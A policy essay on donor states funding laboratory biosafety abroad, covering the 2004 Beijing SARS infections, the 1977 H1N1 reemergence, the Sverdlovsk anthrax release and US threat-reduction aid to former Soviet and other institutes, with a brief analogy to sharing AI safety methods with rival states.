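# Helping other states make their biological laboratories safer, and what this suggests for AI safety

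## Laboratory accidents and the argument for preventing them abroad

Biosafety assistance, which officials usually call capacity building, is money, buildings, equipment, training or rules that one state provides to make another state's laboratories safer. The United States began giving it in the 1990s to institutes that had served the Soviet biological weapons programme, and later extended it to Asia, Africa and the Middle East. France helped China build a maximum-containment laboratory in Wuhan. Some of the recipients were, or later became, the donor's rivals. Donors have mostly justified the expense on the grounds that a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory abroad can make people ill at home. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now make the same argument for helping rival states keep their AI systems safe.

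### Containment, biosafety and biosecurity

Laboratories that handle infectious organisms work at one of four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, which some countries call P1 to P4. Each level adds controls to those of the level below. According to *Biosafety Level Requirements*, a guide from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, staff at BSL-1 work on an open bench with organisms that do not usually make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 is for agents of moderate risk. The doors close by themselves, and staff use a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated and partly enclosed workbench, for any work that might splash or create a fine spray. BSL-3 is for agents that can travel through the air and kill. The ventilation draws air in from the corridor and never recirculates the exhaust, and staff enter through two interlocking doors.

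BSL-4 is for agents that pose a high risk of deadly airborne infection and for which no vaccine or treatment exists. Such a laboratory occupies its own building or an isolated zone of a larger one, with its own air supply, exhaust, vacuum lines and decontamination systems. Exhaust air passes through two high-efficiency filters, and liquid waste is treated before it reaches the sewer. The two designs are the cabinet laboratory, where the pathogen stays inside a sealed box and workers reach it through gloves, and the suit laboratory, where workers wear full-body suits with their own air supply. The suits are kept at a higher pressure than the room, so air leaks outward if one tears. Staff change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out.

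Strictly speaking, the lead scientist and the institution's biosafety staff choose a biosafety level for each project, not for the building, after assessing the organism and the planned procedures. The manual that defines the levels, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is advisory, and other countries classify their laboratories in their own ways. A donor who pays for a BSL-4 building therefore provides the engineering, which is only part of what makes the work safe.

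Biosafety means the practices and equipment that prevent accidental infection or release. Biosecurity means the measures that stop people from stealing, diverting or deliberately misusing pathogens and the knowledge about them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, gives examples of biosecurity measures in its *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*: background checks on staff, inventories of high-risk material, cameras and alarms, and a review of sensitive papers before publication. Many measures, such as locked doors, serve both purposes, but the two can conflict. A freezer label that names the virus inside protects technicians but also helps a thief find it. The conflict is more serious when the recipient of aid is a rival, since the donor may want to improve the recipient's biosafety while suspecting that its government is the party most likely to misuse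 the pathogens.

### The Beijing infections of 2004

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) made more than 8,000 people ill in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the epidemic over on 5 July 2003, but laboratories kept the virus for research. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* reports 17 confirmed infections after that date. Thirteen of them originated in laboratories. Six were laboratory workers, and the other seven were infected through a chain of transmission that began with one of those workers. One of the six worked in Singapore, one in Taipei and four in Beijing, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026).

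Only the Beijing accident led to further infections. In late March 2004 a 26-year-old graduate student fell ill after two weeks' work at the National Institute of Virology. She travelled home by train while ill, and her mother nursed her, caught the disease and died. A hospital nurse also caught it from the student, and CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) links five more cases to close contact with the nurse. A second researcher at the institute fell ill separately in April. The official count was nine cases and one death. Blood tests later showed that two other workers had probably had SARS in February, which brings the total to eleven cases. The authorities quarantined 747 people at the institute.

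There is strong evidence that the virus came from the institute, but weaker evidence on how it got out. By May 2004, WHO's investigators had found no single faulty step and thought they might never find one. *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (Infection Control Today, 2004) reprints what WHO's regional office had concluded by July. All the workers who tested positive had used the same general laboratory, where nobody was supposed to handle live SARS virus. But staff had experimented there with virus that a BSL-3 laboratory in the same institute had treated to inactivate it, and no one had tested whether the treatment worked. WHO called this the most likely cause but did not exclude others.

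On that account, a procedure failed rather than the physical containment, and the infections happened outside the high-containment area. The Taipei case also involved a lapse in procedure, this time in a BSL-4 laboratory. A military scientist in a hurry to travel cleaned up leaking waste without proper protection and then flew to a conference in Singapore. He was infected and abroad before anyone knew of the accident, though he seems to have infected nobody. The Beijing outbreak did not leave China. Officials raised the alarm late, after the virus had passed through two generations of patients, but they then traced contacts within hours, and the outbreak ended. It is good evidence that accidents happen and spread infection locally, and that an ordinary public health response can stop an outbreak.

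### The influenza strain of 1977

The only possible case of a worldwide epidemic in this record is older, and its cause is disputed. In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared almost simultaneously in Tientsin, Liaoning and Jilin in China. H1N1 had stopped circulating two decades earlier. The outbreak became known as "Russian flu" because the Soviet Union was the first to report it to WHO, and by early 1978 the virus had reached Britain and the United States. It was mild. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) gives a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, compared with 6 for ordinary seasonal influenza. Almost everyone who fell ill was 26 or younger, because older people had been exposed to the virus before. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, 76 percent of the total, fell ill in nine days.

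Influenza viruses mutate constantly, but the 1977 virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, so it had presumably been kept frozen in the years between. Most researchers now agree on this, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes human introduction as a "near-certainty". Researchers still disagree about how the virus reached people. WHO ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, but it relied on statements from Soviet and Chinese laboratories that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time.

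Rozo and Gronvall compare three explanations: a deliberate release, an accident in a research laboratory, and a live vaccine trial that went wrong. They think the vaccine trial is the most likely. A single laboratory accident doesn't easily explain why near-identical viruses appeared in three places at once. Many of the 1977 samples could not grow at higher temperatures, which is typical of viruses weakened for live vaccines, and both Soviet and Chinese institutes had been testing such vaccines on people. They also had a motive, because an outbreak of swine influenza at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in 1976 had revived interest in H1N1 vaccines. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that this interest was strong enough for WHO's experts to urge extreme caution with live H1N1 vaccines that April. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu told a colleague,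 Peter Palese, that the virus came from trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to it, but this was a private remark reported second hand, so it doesn't settle the matter.

Newer genetic work strengthens the case for human handling. Havens, Kosakovsky Pond and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of natural selection preceding human viral epidemics and pandemics*, found a change in the pattern of selection on the virus before it reappeared, as one would expect if scientists had repeatedly transferred it between cell cultures, eggs or animals. Vaccine developers and research laboratories both do this, so the finding doesn't show which route the virus took. Dhawan and colleagues list 1977 as an accidental release during laboratory work, but they too think it plausible that a vaccine facility thawed the old strain, so part of the disagreement is over what to call a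 laboratory accident.

The distinction matters to a donor. If researchers deliberately gave people a virus that had not been weakened enough, better cabinets and air filters would not have prevented the outbreak, but stricter rules on human trials might have. Rozo and Gronvall also noted that the laboratory explanation became more popular once critics of gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger properties) began to cite the 1977 outbreak as a warning. They concluded in 2015 that probably no laboratory accident had yet caused a global epidemic.

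### The argument in steps

The shared-harm argument is the claim that a state should pay for safety abroad because an accident there can harm it too. It can be set out like this:

1. Accidents happen in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. *Premise:* the risk in the recipient's laboratories is large enough to matter.
2. Some accidents spread across borders. *Premise:* the pathogen passes readily between hosts, and local officials fail to stop it in time.
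3. The donor is exposed. *Premise:* the donor cannot keep the outbreak out, or can do so only at great cost.
4. Prevention at the source is cheaper than response. *Premise:* the aid really does lower the risk, and does not bring about so much extra dangerous work that the gain disappears.
5. So the donor should pay, out of self-interest and whatever it thinks of the recipient.

Dhawan and colleagues collected 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 caused cases in the community and 29 caused deaths. The rate of leaks can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many leaks went unreported or how much laboratory work was done in that period. Leaks that make people outside the laboratory ill are also more likely to be recorded.

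The evidence for spread across borders is much thinner. Apart from 1977, the most striking candidate is the 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes carry between horses and people. It began in Venezuela, crossed into Colombia, and caused at least 100,000 human cases and about 300 deaths. The virus matched a strain that a Venezuelan laboratory used in its diagnostic reagents. Many investigators concluded that it had escaped, though some of them reconsidered after later outbreaks of a closely related virus far from any such laboratory. Pathogens also cross borders by post, as in 2005, when test kits containing H2N2 influenza went by mistake to laboratories in 18 countries. That subtype had not circulated in people since 1968, and WHO and the CDC had to tell the recipients to destroy the kits.

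Whether a laboratory accident could spread abroad depends largely on the organism. In 2019, a leak from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, infected more than 10,000 people with *Brucella*, a bacterium that people normally catch from livestock, but the disaster remained local. A donor may have excellent reasons to pay for securing a collection of *Brucella* or anthrax, such as preventing theft, but the risk of a spreading epidemic is not one of them.

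For diseases that do spread between people, it is hard to deny that countries are exposed to outbreaks abroad. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) describes an "epidemiologically interdependent world", and COVID-19 supported that description, however the dispute over its origin is resolved.

The claim about cost is easiest to examine as an inequality. Let *c* be the cost of the aid, Δ*p* the amount by which it lowers the probability of a serious escape, *q* the chance that such an escape reaches the donor, and *L* the donor's loss if it does. Leaving aside any other benefit, the aid pays for itself when

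*c* < Δ*p* × *q* × *L*.

To take invented numbers, if *L* is $100 billion and *q* is one in ten, a programme that costs $10 million breaks even if it lowers the probability of an escape by one in a thousand. The threshold is this low because *L* is so large, which gives the argument most of its force. It also weakens the argument, because almost any programme looks worthwhile on such figures and a reduction of one in a thousand is too small to observe. Δ*p* can also be negative, meaning that the programme raises the risk. If better equipment halves the risk of each experiment and the laboratory then does three times as many, the total risk rises by half. The activity effect is this increase in dangerous work when the work becomes safer or easier to do.

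Real cases show how cheap prevention can be. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from damaged drains at Pirbright in England, a site that housed a government institute and a vaccine manufacturer. The outbreak cost an estimated £200 million, and repairing the drains would have cost far less. But although people at the site knew about the damage beforehand, and Britain was in charge, was itself at risk and had the money, nobody made the repair. Foreign funding may not prevent accidents caused by neglect rather than poverty.

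The Pentagon's Biological Threat Reduction Program (BTRP), for some years called the Cooperative Biological Engagement Program, aims to counter biological threats "at the source, before the threat can reach the homeland", as Chaney (2021), in *Detecting and Deterring Biological Threats, Then and Now*, puts it for the agency that runs it. This aim covers natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks as well as accidents, so the case for the programme does not depend on accidents alone. Among the successes Chaney cites, Thai scientists with equipment and training from BTRP identified the first COVID-19 case outside China. Such early warning has great value, but it is part of responding to outbreaks more than preventing them.

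### What donors supply

The largest thing a donor can offer is to build a new laboratory or repair an old one. Donors can also supply equipment, from biosafety cabinets and filters to diagnostic machines. Some training prepares people to teach others. BTRP, for example, has trained risk assessors and trainers in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt. Donors can help draft laws, standards and inspection systems too. After the Beijing outbreak, WHO recommended that countries adopt a biosafety law, an independent advisory body, accreditation for laboratories and health checks for their workers.

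Pathogen inventories record which strains an institution holds, where they are and who may access them. The institution can use them to notice a missing vial, and a donor that helps compile them learns what the recipient has. In joint research, scientists from both countries work on the same organisms, sometimes for years after construction ends. The donor learns about daily practice in a way no inspection allows, and the recipient's scientists become more skilled at working with dangerous pathogens.

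The SARS infections came mostly from bad procedure. Investigators found poor records, faulty equipment and an undertrained student in Singapore; shifts of 12 to 14 hours and no incident reporting system in Taipei; and an inactivation method that no one had checked in Beijing. Training and rules address such failures more directly than a new building does, and they add less to what the recipient can do with a pathogen.

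### Two articles of the Biological Weapons Convention

Any state that gives such help also acts under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful purpose. Article III forbids members to transfer such agents, or weapons and equipment for using them, to anyone, or "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" others to acquire them. Article X commits members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses, and calls on them to apply the treaty without hampering one another's economic and technological development.

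The two are in tension in practice, even though on paper one concerns weapons and the other peaceful work. This is because most of the objects in question are dual use, serving protective and military purposes equally well. A fermenter can grow vaccine or anthrax. Safety equipment is also dual use, since people who make weapons need protection from them. A foreign donor who had supplied a sound exhaust filter to the Soviet plant that released anthrax over Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have saved the people downwind, but would also have helped the plant keep working.

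Whether a shipment fulfils Article X or breaches Article III thus depends on what the recipient intends to do with it, and the treaty provides few means of finding out. Patrick and Barton describe its monitoring and verification provisions as weak and its staff and budget as meagre. A donor has to judge the recipient's intentions for itself, and that judgement must remain correct for as long as the building stands. For decades, developing countries have cited Article X against Western controls on exports of biological equipment, and Western governments have answered that Article III obliges them to be careful.

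The same argument can be made about AI. A developer in one country may lose control of a powerful AI system or release one that fails dangerously, and the damage may spread to other countries over shared networks. A state with an effective AI safety method (a technique, test or procedure that keeps such systems reliable and under human control) would then have a selfish reason to share it, even with a rival.

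## Former Soviet biological weapons institutes

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. American officials suspected for years that the programme existed, and much of their suspicion came from an accident. After 1991, the United States began paying some of the institutes that had worked for the programme.

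### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. The Soviet Union said diseased livestock and tainted meat had infected 96 people, 64 of whom died. In early 1980 the Carter administration publicly blamed an accident with a biological agent. But when the CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to look at its evidence, he doubted that an accidental release had caused the deaths, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

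Meselson kept asking to visit, and he and his colleagues reached the city in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a government list of 68 dead. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identifies 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The team worked out where the patients had been in the daytime during the first week of April. Nearly all of those they could place had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long, from a military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of Monday 2 April and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Five of the patients were reservists who lived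 and worked elsewhere but attended classes that week at an army base inside the strip. This pattern can be explained by a cloud of spores but not by tainted meat.

Dhawan and colleagues report that workers at the facility removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and that the machines then ran for several hours.

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 epidemic. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he told a newspaper that the KGB had privately admitted at the time that "our military development was the cause". He added that the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, had ordered the defence minister to close the laboratories, but that the work had moved to another region, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). However, the chairman of the committee Yeltsin had set up to oversee biological disarmament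 later doubted that the infection came from the military site.

Sverdlovsk remains the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since the Convention took effect, but it is a poor example for the shared-harm argument. The release killed people and animals downwind, but anthrax does not pass from person to person, so nobody abroad was at risk. Other governments worried because the accident suggested that the Soviet Union was making weapons it had promised not to make, and the Soviet government then lied about it for over a decade.

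### Institutes without money

Much of the weapons work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that the Soviet government created in 1973 and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At their peak, Biopreparat and four military institutes employed about 60,000 people. Roughly 9,000 of them were scientists who had knowledge useful for making weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2002 briefing *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*.

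American attention went mainly to two of the civilian institutes. Vector, at Koltsovo in Siberia, specialised in viruses. It holds one of the world's two authorised collections of smallpox virus (the other is at the CDC in Atlanta) and also kept more than 15,000 other viral strains, including Ebola and Marburg. The State Research Center for Applied Microbiology, usually called Obolensk after its town, worked on bacteria. Its collection of about 2,000 microorganisms included genetically engineered strains of anthrax.

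Yeltsin renounced the weapons programme in 1992, and Russia cut the institutes' funding. The most complete account of what followed is *Biological Weapons* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. The auditors visited six institutes in December 1999 and found impressive equipment next to severely decayed buildings. The operating budget of the institute at Obolensk had fallen from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999. Senior scientists earned between $40 and $80 a month.

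The United States and Britain had first tried to learn about these institutes by inspecting them. In 1992 they agreed with Russia on a system of mutual visits, and their inspectors saw some of the non-military institutes. Russia asked in return to inspect private drug companies in the West. It claimed to have found evidence of an American weapons programme and halted the visits in 1994, and it never opened its military institutes.

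American funding began the same year. Some of it went through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia had founded in 1992 to give former weapons scientists peaceful work. The rest went through an Energy Department scheme that paired institutes with American national laboratories and companies. The Pentagon had supplied part of the money from the start, and in 1998 it opened its own biological programme, which became the Biological Threat Reduction Program and later expanded to other regions.

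### The reasons given to Congress

Officials offered several reasons for the spending, and preventing accidents was the least prominent of them.

The effort was originally meant to prevent a "brain drain". Officials feared that scientists who could not live on their salaries would sell their skills to hostile states or terrorists. In late 1997 the administration decided to expand the effort greatly because Iran and other countries had stepped up their approaches to the institutes. By then the concern extended to whole institutes as well as individual scientists, since a bankrupt institute might accept a research contract from anyone.

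It is hard to say how great this danger was. Directors at the six institutes told GAO that most of the scientists who had left were in the United States or Europe. None knew of a colleague who had gone to a country of concern, though Biopreparat's former deputy head and some press reports described such cases. Officials at three institutes remembered foreign representatives proposing questionable research, and said they had refused because they had promised the Americans to turn down such offers. Their account is direct evidence that the grants worked, but their budgets depended on the grants. The State and Defense Departments claimed success at more than 15 institutes and supported the claim with classified evidence. The Congressional Research Service noted that some observers thought the problem overstated, since most weapons scientists were attached to their home towns and hard to lure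 away. But a scientist could advise a foreign programme without leaving home.

The projects were also meant to show Americans what the institutes were doing, since there were few other ways to get inside after the 1992 inspections failed. When the Pentagon started its own programme in 1998, the government regarded greater openness at these sites as a "national security imperative", according to the National Academies' *Countering Biological Threats*. By 1999 the projects had given Americans some access to more than 30 of about 50 institutes, including 15 of the 20 in Russia that the State Department considered most important. The Pentagon told Congress in January 2000 that it had "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector and Obolensk were not then doing offensive work.

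Officials also wanted to secure the pathogens. A thumbnail-sized vial can hold enough dried anthrax spores to start a culture, and X-ray machines cannot detect it. A non-governmental report had described several thefts or diversions of dangerous pathogens from institutes in Russia, Georgia and Kazakhstan.

Accidents were usually mentioned together with theft. The Congressional Research Service's list of policy objectives has no separate entry for accidents and mentions leaks alongside sale, theft and the revival of a weapons programme. The briefing describes the biosafety projects mainly as a way to make the institutes safe for visiting scientists. It adds that these projects, together with joint research, gave American officials routine access to the institutes, so improving biosafety was partly a means to that end.

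The planned budget for 2000 to 2004 was about $220 million. Roughly half was for moving scientists into civilian research, $36 million for joint research on defences against biological weapons, $39 million for dismantling facilities and $40 million for security and safety together. Even if all of that $40 million had gone to biosafety, it would have been less than a fifth of the total.

Concern about a brain drain was the main reason for the funding, at least until 2000, and access to the institutes was the second. This weakens the programme as a precedent for helping a rival purely because its accidents endanger everyone. That argument would have been strong only at Vector, which held smallpox, because the disease spreads from person to person and few people have been vaccinated since its eradication. But the officials who argued for the money seldom made that argument.

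### What the United States paid for

Between 1994 and 1999 the United States allocated about $20 million to joint research, which supported more than 2,200 people, at least 745 of them senior weapons scientists. Spending then grew quickly. The National Research Council's *The Biological Threat Reduction Program of the Department of Defense* (2007) puts the Pentagon's biological programme at more than $430 million for fiscal years 1998 to 2007, across six former Soviet states. Other departments also spent money. By fiscal year 2009 the Pentagon programme's cumulative budget had reached almost $800 million.

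The table shows the main activities up to 2007.

| Place | Main activities |
|---|---|
| Russia | Joint research at former weapons institutes, in the end only on smallpox; security and safety improvements at Vector, Obolensk and four other institutes |
| Kazakhstan | Dismantling of the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, at a projected cost of $10 million; protection of pathogen collections; joint research; disease surveillance |
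| Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea | Destruction of 150 tons of buried anthrax from the Soviet testing ground |
| Georgia | Destruction of a plant that could produce animal viruses; joint research; a $60 million reference laboratory with a BSL-3 unit |
| Uzbekistan | Joint research; security improvements; disease surveillance |
| Azerbaijan | Joint research; disease surveillance; transfer of pathogen strains to the United States |
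| Ukraine | Training and regulations on laboratory safety and security |

At Vector and Obolensk, the first round of security work cost an estimated $1 million to $1.5 million per institute. Contractors were to install fences, sensors and cameras, improve safety inside the laboratories and train guards. A later round would introduce procedures for tracking the pathogens. Members of the National Research Council's committee who saw such improvements thought they were necessary and were impressed by the results. But they complained that American contractors ignored the institutes' long experience of guarding dangerous strains, and that some of the biosafety courses were too simple for their audience.

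The dismantling projects produced the clearest results. Engineers removed the equipment from the Stepnogorsk factory, which had been the largest of its kind in the world, so nobody had to judge how its owners intended to use it. Kazakhstan had signed an agreement that allowed the work. The Pentagon wanted to dismantle plants in Russia too but never obtained an agreement there, although Russia converted some plants to civilian production itself. American aid in Russia therefore mostly improved and sustained institutes that could in principle have returned to weapons work.

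### Safeguards, and how much each could reveal

Before an institute received American money, its leaders had to promise that it would do no offensive research and would not help others acquire weapons. An institute that broke the promise would lose its funding. This gave directors a reason to refuse Iranian offers, and an excuse for doing so. But the promise alone did not show whether an institute was keeping it, and it did not bind institutes that received no American money.

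Officials from several agencies then reviewed each proposal for scientific merit, effect on policy and potential for misuse. They could reject a project or ask for changes, and the Energy Department stopped funding new projects that reviewers judged to be high risk. Reviewers can catch a dangerous plan this way, but they cannot know whether a scientist will follow the plan he submitted or what he will do with the results later. There were also too few reviewers, and many proposals waited for months.

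Financial controls were stricter. The Moscow centre paid grants directly into scientists' bank accounts, so directors could not divert them. Its managers checked the accounts every quarter, and an institute received its overheads only after a final audit. By 1999 the Pentagon's contract auditors had also examined the controls on ten biological projects. These controls made the money difficult to steal, but the auditors did not examine the experiments. The senior scientists spent an average of 174 days a year on the centre's projects, and the audits did not cover what they did for the rest of the year.

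American and other foreign collaborators were better placed to notice something wrong, because a scientist who knows the field can recognise results that don't fit a project's stated purpose or equipment it does not need. The amount of contact varied, but collaborators typically met project leaders at least once a year and kept in touch between meetings by email and other means. For moderately sensitive work, the Pentagon planned to station a former military biologist in Moscow who would travel to the institutes. For the most sensitive work, such as the smallpox research at Vector, it wanted an American scientist in the laboratory throughout. Each would cost about $250,000 a year, and the arrangement could have taken up to half of the Pentagon's budget for joint research. In 2000 Russia had not yet agreed to let Americans live and work at the institutes, and Pentagon officials said they would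 not fund the most sensitive projects until it did.

Even a permanent collaborator sees only one laboratory. Russia's Defence Ministry ran at least four former weapons institutes that no American had entered, and the programme did not fund them. A list of the Pentagon's joint research projects, published by the National Academies, includes Sergiev Posad, a town with a military virology institute, and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) as possible future locations. But the National Research Council thought in 2007 that foreigners were unlikely to get into the military sites. Excluding these sites kept American money out of the most suspicious places, but it also meant that American scientists learned least about the institutes that most worried their government.

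GAO described all these measures but did not test how well they worked. Its main criticism, which American officials agreed with, was that none of them could stop a Russian scientist from taking skills or results from an approved project to a closed military institute.

### The objection that aid freed money for weapons

GAO warned in a report that aid to some institutes might let Russia spend the money it saved on others that the United States could not enter. The report worried Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. He called for Congress to make sure that the programme had no "unintended consequences that could jeopardize national security", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. Threat reduction aid more generally came with certification requirements, and analysts debated the president's power to waive them so that the programmes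 could go ahead (Congressional Research Service, 2009).

The State, Defense and Energy Departments replied that the benefits far outweighed the remaining risks. They argued that neglecting the institutes would be more dangerous, because it would leave them open to other buyers, and that access had made the departments more confident that the institutes they funded were not working on weapons. These are sensible reasons to help, but they do not resolve the objection about money, which concerns the institutes that the Americans could not visit.

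A better answer is that little of the money reached the institutes, which limited what anyone could divert. Of the $20 million spent up to 1999, about $8.5 million went through the Moscow centre and $11.7 million through the Energy Department. GAO had found that only 37 percent of the Energy Department scheme's money reached the institutes, while the rest paid for American laboratories and companies. If that proportion also held for the biological projects, the institutes received at most about $13 million, or about $2 million a year. Obolensk alone had lost more than ten times that much in annual funding. In the Pentagon's later research projects, American organisations received almost three quarters of the money between 1998 and 2007, which participants abroad resented, and direct grants came to only $9 million. The $220 million expansion raised the limit on what could be diverted but did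 not remove it.

Aid frees a government's money only if the government would have paid for the same thing itself, and Russia had largely stopped paying. Biopreparat's former deputy head told GAO that its leaders tolerated foreign funding because they had no money of their own, and the grants kept the institutes running. If he was right, the aid freed very little Russian money for weapons work elsewhere.

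But his account supports a different objection, that the aid preserved a capacity that would otherwise have declined. Institute directors confirmed that American grants helped them keep their core scientists. State and Defense officials accepted that joint research might also maintain skills useful for weapons. Biopreparat, still led by a Soviet-era general, had recently dismissed the director of an institute that received substantial American funding. It evidently kept some influence over institutes it no longer paid for.

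A grant that stops a virologist from leaving for Iran also keeps him available to the Russian state. This is the more serious worry, because the programme's whole purpose was to keep scientists employed. Joint research on dangerous pathogens made it worse by exercising the skills needed for weapons work. Defense officials answered that the Americans had more to learn than to teach, because they believed former Soviet scientists were at least 20 years ahead in understanding biological weapons. But joint research could still keep those scientists in practice, even if it taught them nothing new.

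Nobody could settle the question by measurement. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Senate testimony on the wider effort to secure Soviet weapons, attributed this to Russian limits on access and the difficulty of judging how aid affects a scientist's motives.

### The decline of cooperation with Russia

By 2007 the Pentagon had little biological work left in Russia. It was finishing security and safety improvements at six institutes and had cut joint research back to smallpox. It still had no formal agreement with Russia to carry out the programme, so it could not undertake larger construction projects like those under way in other former Soviet states.

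Much of this retreat was the Pentagon's own choice. According to the National Research Council, Pentagon officials had feared for years that Russia would misuse results from research on dangerous pathogens, and had repeatedly delayed projects for that reason. The committee knew of no sign of such misuse. It thought the Pentagon was giving up valuable contacts, and a senior Russian scientist complained that the Americans were leaving just as their investment in training and equipment could begin to bring benefits. The Russian authorities also distrusted the Pentagon's motives, and later made public accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine.

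Russia also created difficulties for the Moscow science centre. Its parliament had never ratified the agreement that created the centre, so after 13 years the centre still had only temporary legal status. The National Research Council describes disputes over the centre's tax exemption, its Russian staff and the refund of taxes that Russia should not have collected. Other American departments were also cutting back. The Agriculture Department's joint research programme, which the committee considered a model of good value, shrank from $6 million in 2006 to $2 million in 2007.

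The fences, cameras and laboratory improvements remained after the cooperation ended, as did personal ties between scientists. Russia was also richer by then, and the National Academies thought it might be the only recipient able to continue the work without American money. Regular access to the institutes, however, stopped. The Pentagon's "high confidence" in Vector and Obolensk had depended on frequent visits, and it concerned what the institutes were doing in 2000, not what they might do later.

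According to the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, Russia is building a new BSL-4 laboratory at a military virology facility that has worked with Ebola, Marburg and smallpox. The newsletter reports this in one sentence, without evidence. The description fits the institute at Sergiev Posad, one of the places that American inspectors, auditors and collaborators never entered.

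## Laboratory aid beyond Russia and what it achieved

As the Biological Threat Reduction Program wound down its work in Russia, it grew elsewhere. In 2007 it operated in six former Soviet states. Ling's *Pentagon Cuts Threaten Programs That Secure Loose Nukes* reports that by 2025 it worked with 35 countries. Most of the newer partners discussed here, such as Iraq, the Philippines, Kenya and Uganda, were poor or unstable but were not American rivals. Their experience is of little use for judging the political risk of helping a rival, but it is more useful for judging whether laboratory aid makes laboratories safer.

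### From weapons scientists to animal clinics

American laboratory aid in Iraq began, as it had in Russia, with worry about weapons scientists. After Saddam Hussein's government fell in 2003, the State Department wanted to engage those who had worked in his weapons programmes. *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005) Through Cooperative Bioengagement* (Standley, Sorrell and colleagues, 2015) describes a fellowship scheme, founded in 2008, that sent Iraqi scientists to American institutions for three to six months to work on a research project. The Pentagon added a scheme for biologists in 2014.

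By 2021 the work in Iraq was quite different. In *DTRA's Biological Threat Reduction Program works to improve biosurveillance, biosecurity, and biosafety*, Chaney (2021) reports that the programme had renovated and equipped a veterinary laboratory in Muthanna province and, with the CDC, trained doctors and vets to investigate outbreaks. Chaney, who writes for the Pentagon agency that runs the programme, says the laboratory work was meant to let Iraq detect dangerous pathogens safely and to make it harder for extremist groups to get hold of them.

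Cooperation with the Philippines, which never had a weapons programme to dismantle, began in 2016. The Americans renovated seven regional laboratories that diagnose animal diseases and trained more than 2,000 staff of the agriculture department, who later used the training against African swine fever, a disease that kills pigs but does not infect people. *The United States and the Philippines Partnership to Defend against Disease Outbreaks* (Chaney, 2021) also describes a request from Mindanao State University, which fighters allied with Islamic State occupied in 2017 during the siege of Marawi. Afterwards the university could not tell whether the fighters had taken any pathogens, and in 2018 its president asked the Americans for help. Their assessment team found that the university held no dangerous pathogens but hoped to study some in future, and the team offered training in laboratory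 safety and security.

The training was sensible if the research was going ahead anyway. But it is also a small example of how the activity effect can arise, because it made it easier for the university to start dangerous work.

By 2020 the programme's official tasks included securing pathogen collections, making laboratories safer, detecting outbreaks, joint research and cyber security. The National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020) treats natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks as one range of threats, partly because it can be hard to tell at first which has occurred. But the choice of countries still followed the older concern with weapons rather than a fear of imported disease. The programme did not operate in Latin America, even though yellow fever, dengue and Zika were spreading there, because the officials who decided on new regions saw no significant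 threat of biological terrorism.

The State Department runs a parallel scheme, the Biosecurity Engagement Program. It has paid for risk assessments, laboratory security improvements, courses, research grants and national associations of biosafety professionals. It also brings police and health officials together to prevent attacks. Like the Pentagon, it chose countries based on the threat it saw in them. However, Standley and colleagues note that such programmes do not always clearly define how they judge threats.

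### What donors and hosts wanted

A health minister in a poor country has more urgent problems than biological weapons. Standley and colleagues examined how far donors' aims matched their partners' needs. They took the published aims of four programmes (the two American ones, a British one and a Canadian one) and sorted them into biosafety and biosecurity, disease surveillance, and joint research. They then compared these aims with the public health goals of the International Health Regulations and the Global Health Security Agenda. The Regulations are a binding agreement that requires 196 states to be able to detect, assess, report and respond to health emergencies that could cross borders. The Agenda is a voluntary partnership launched in 2014 to speed up this work.

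The need was certainly there. By June 2014 only 64 of the 196 states said they had the minimum abilities that the regulations require.

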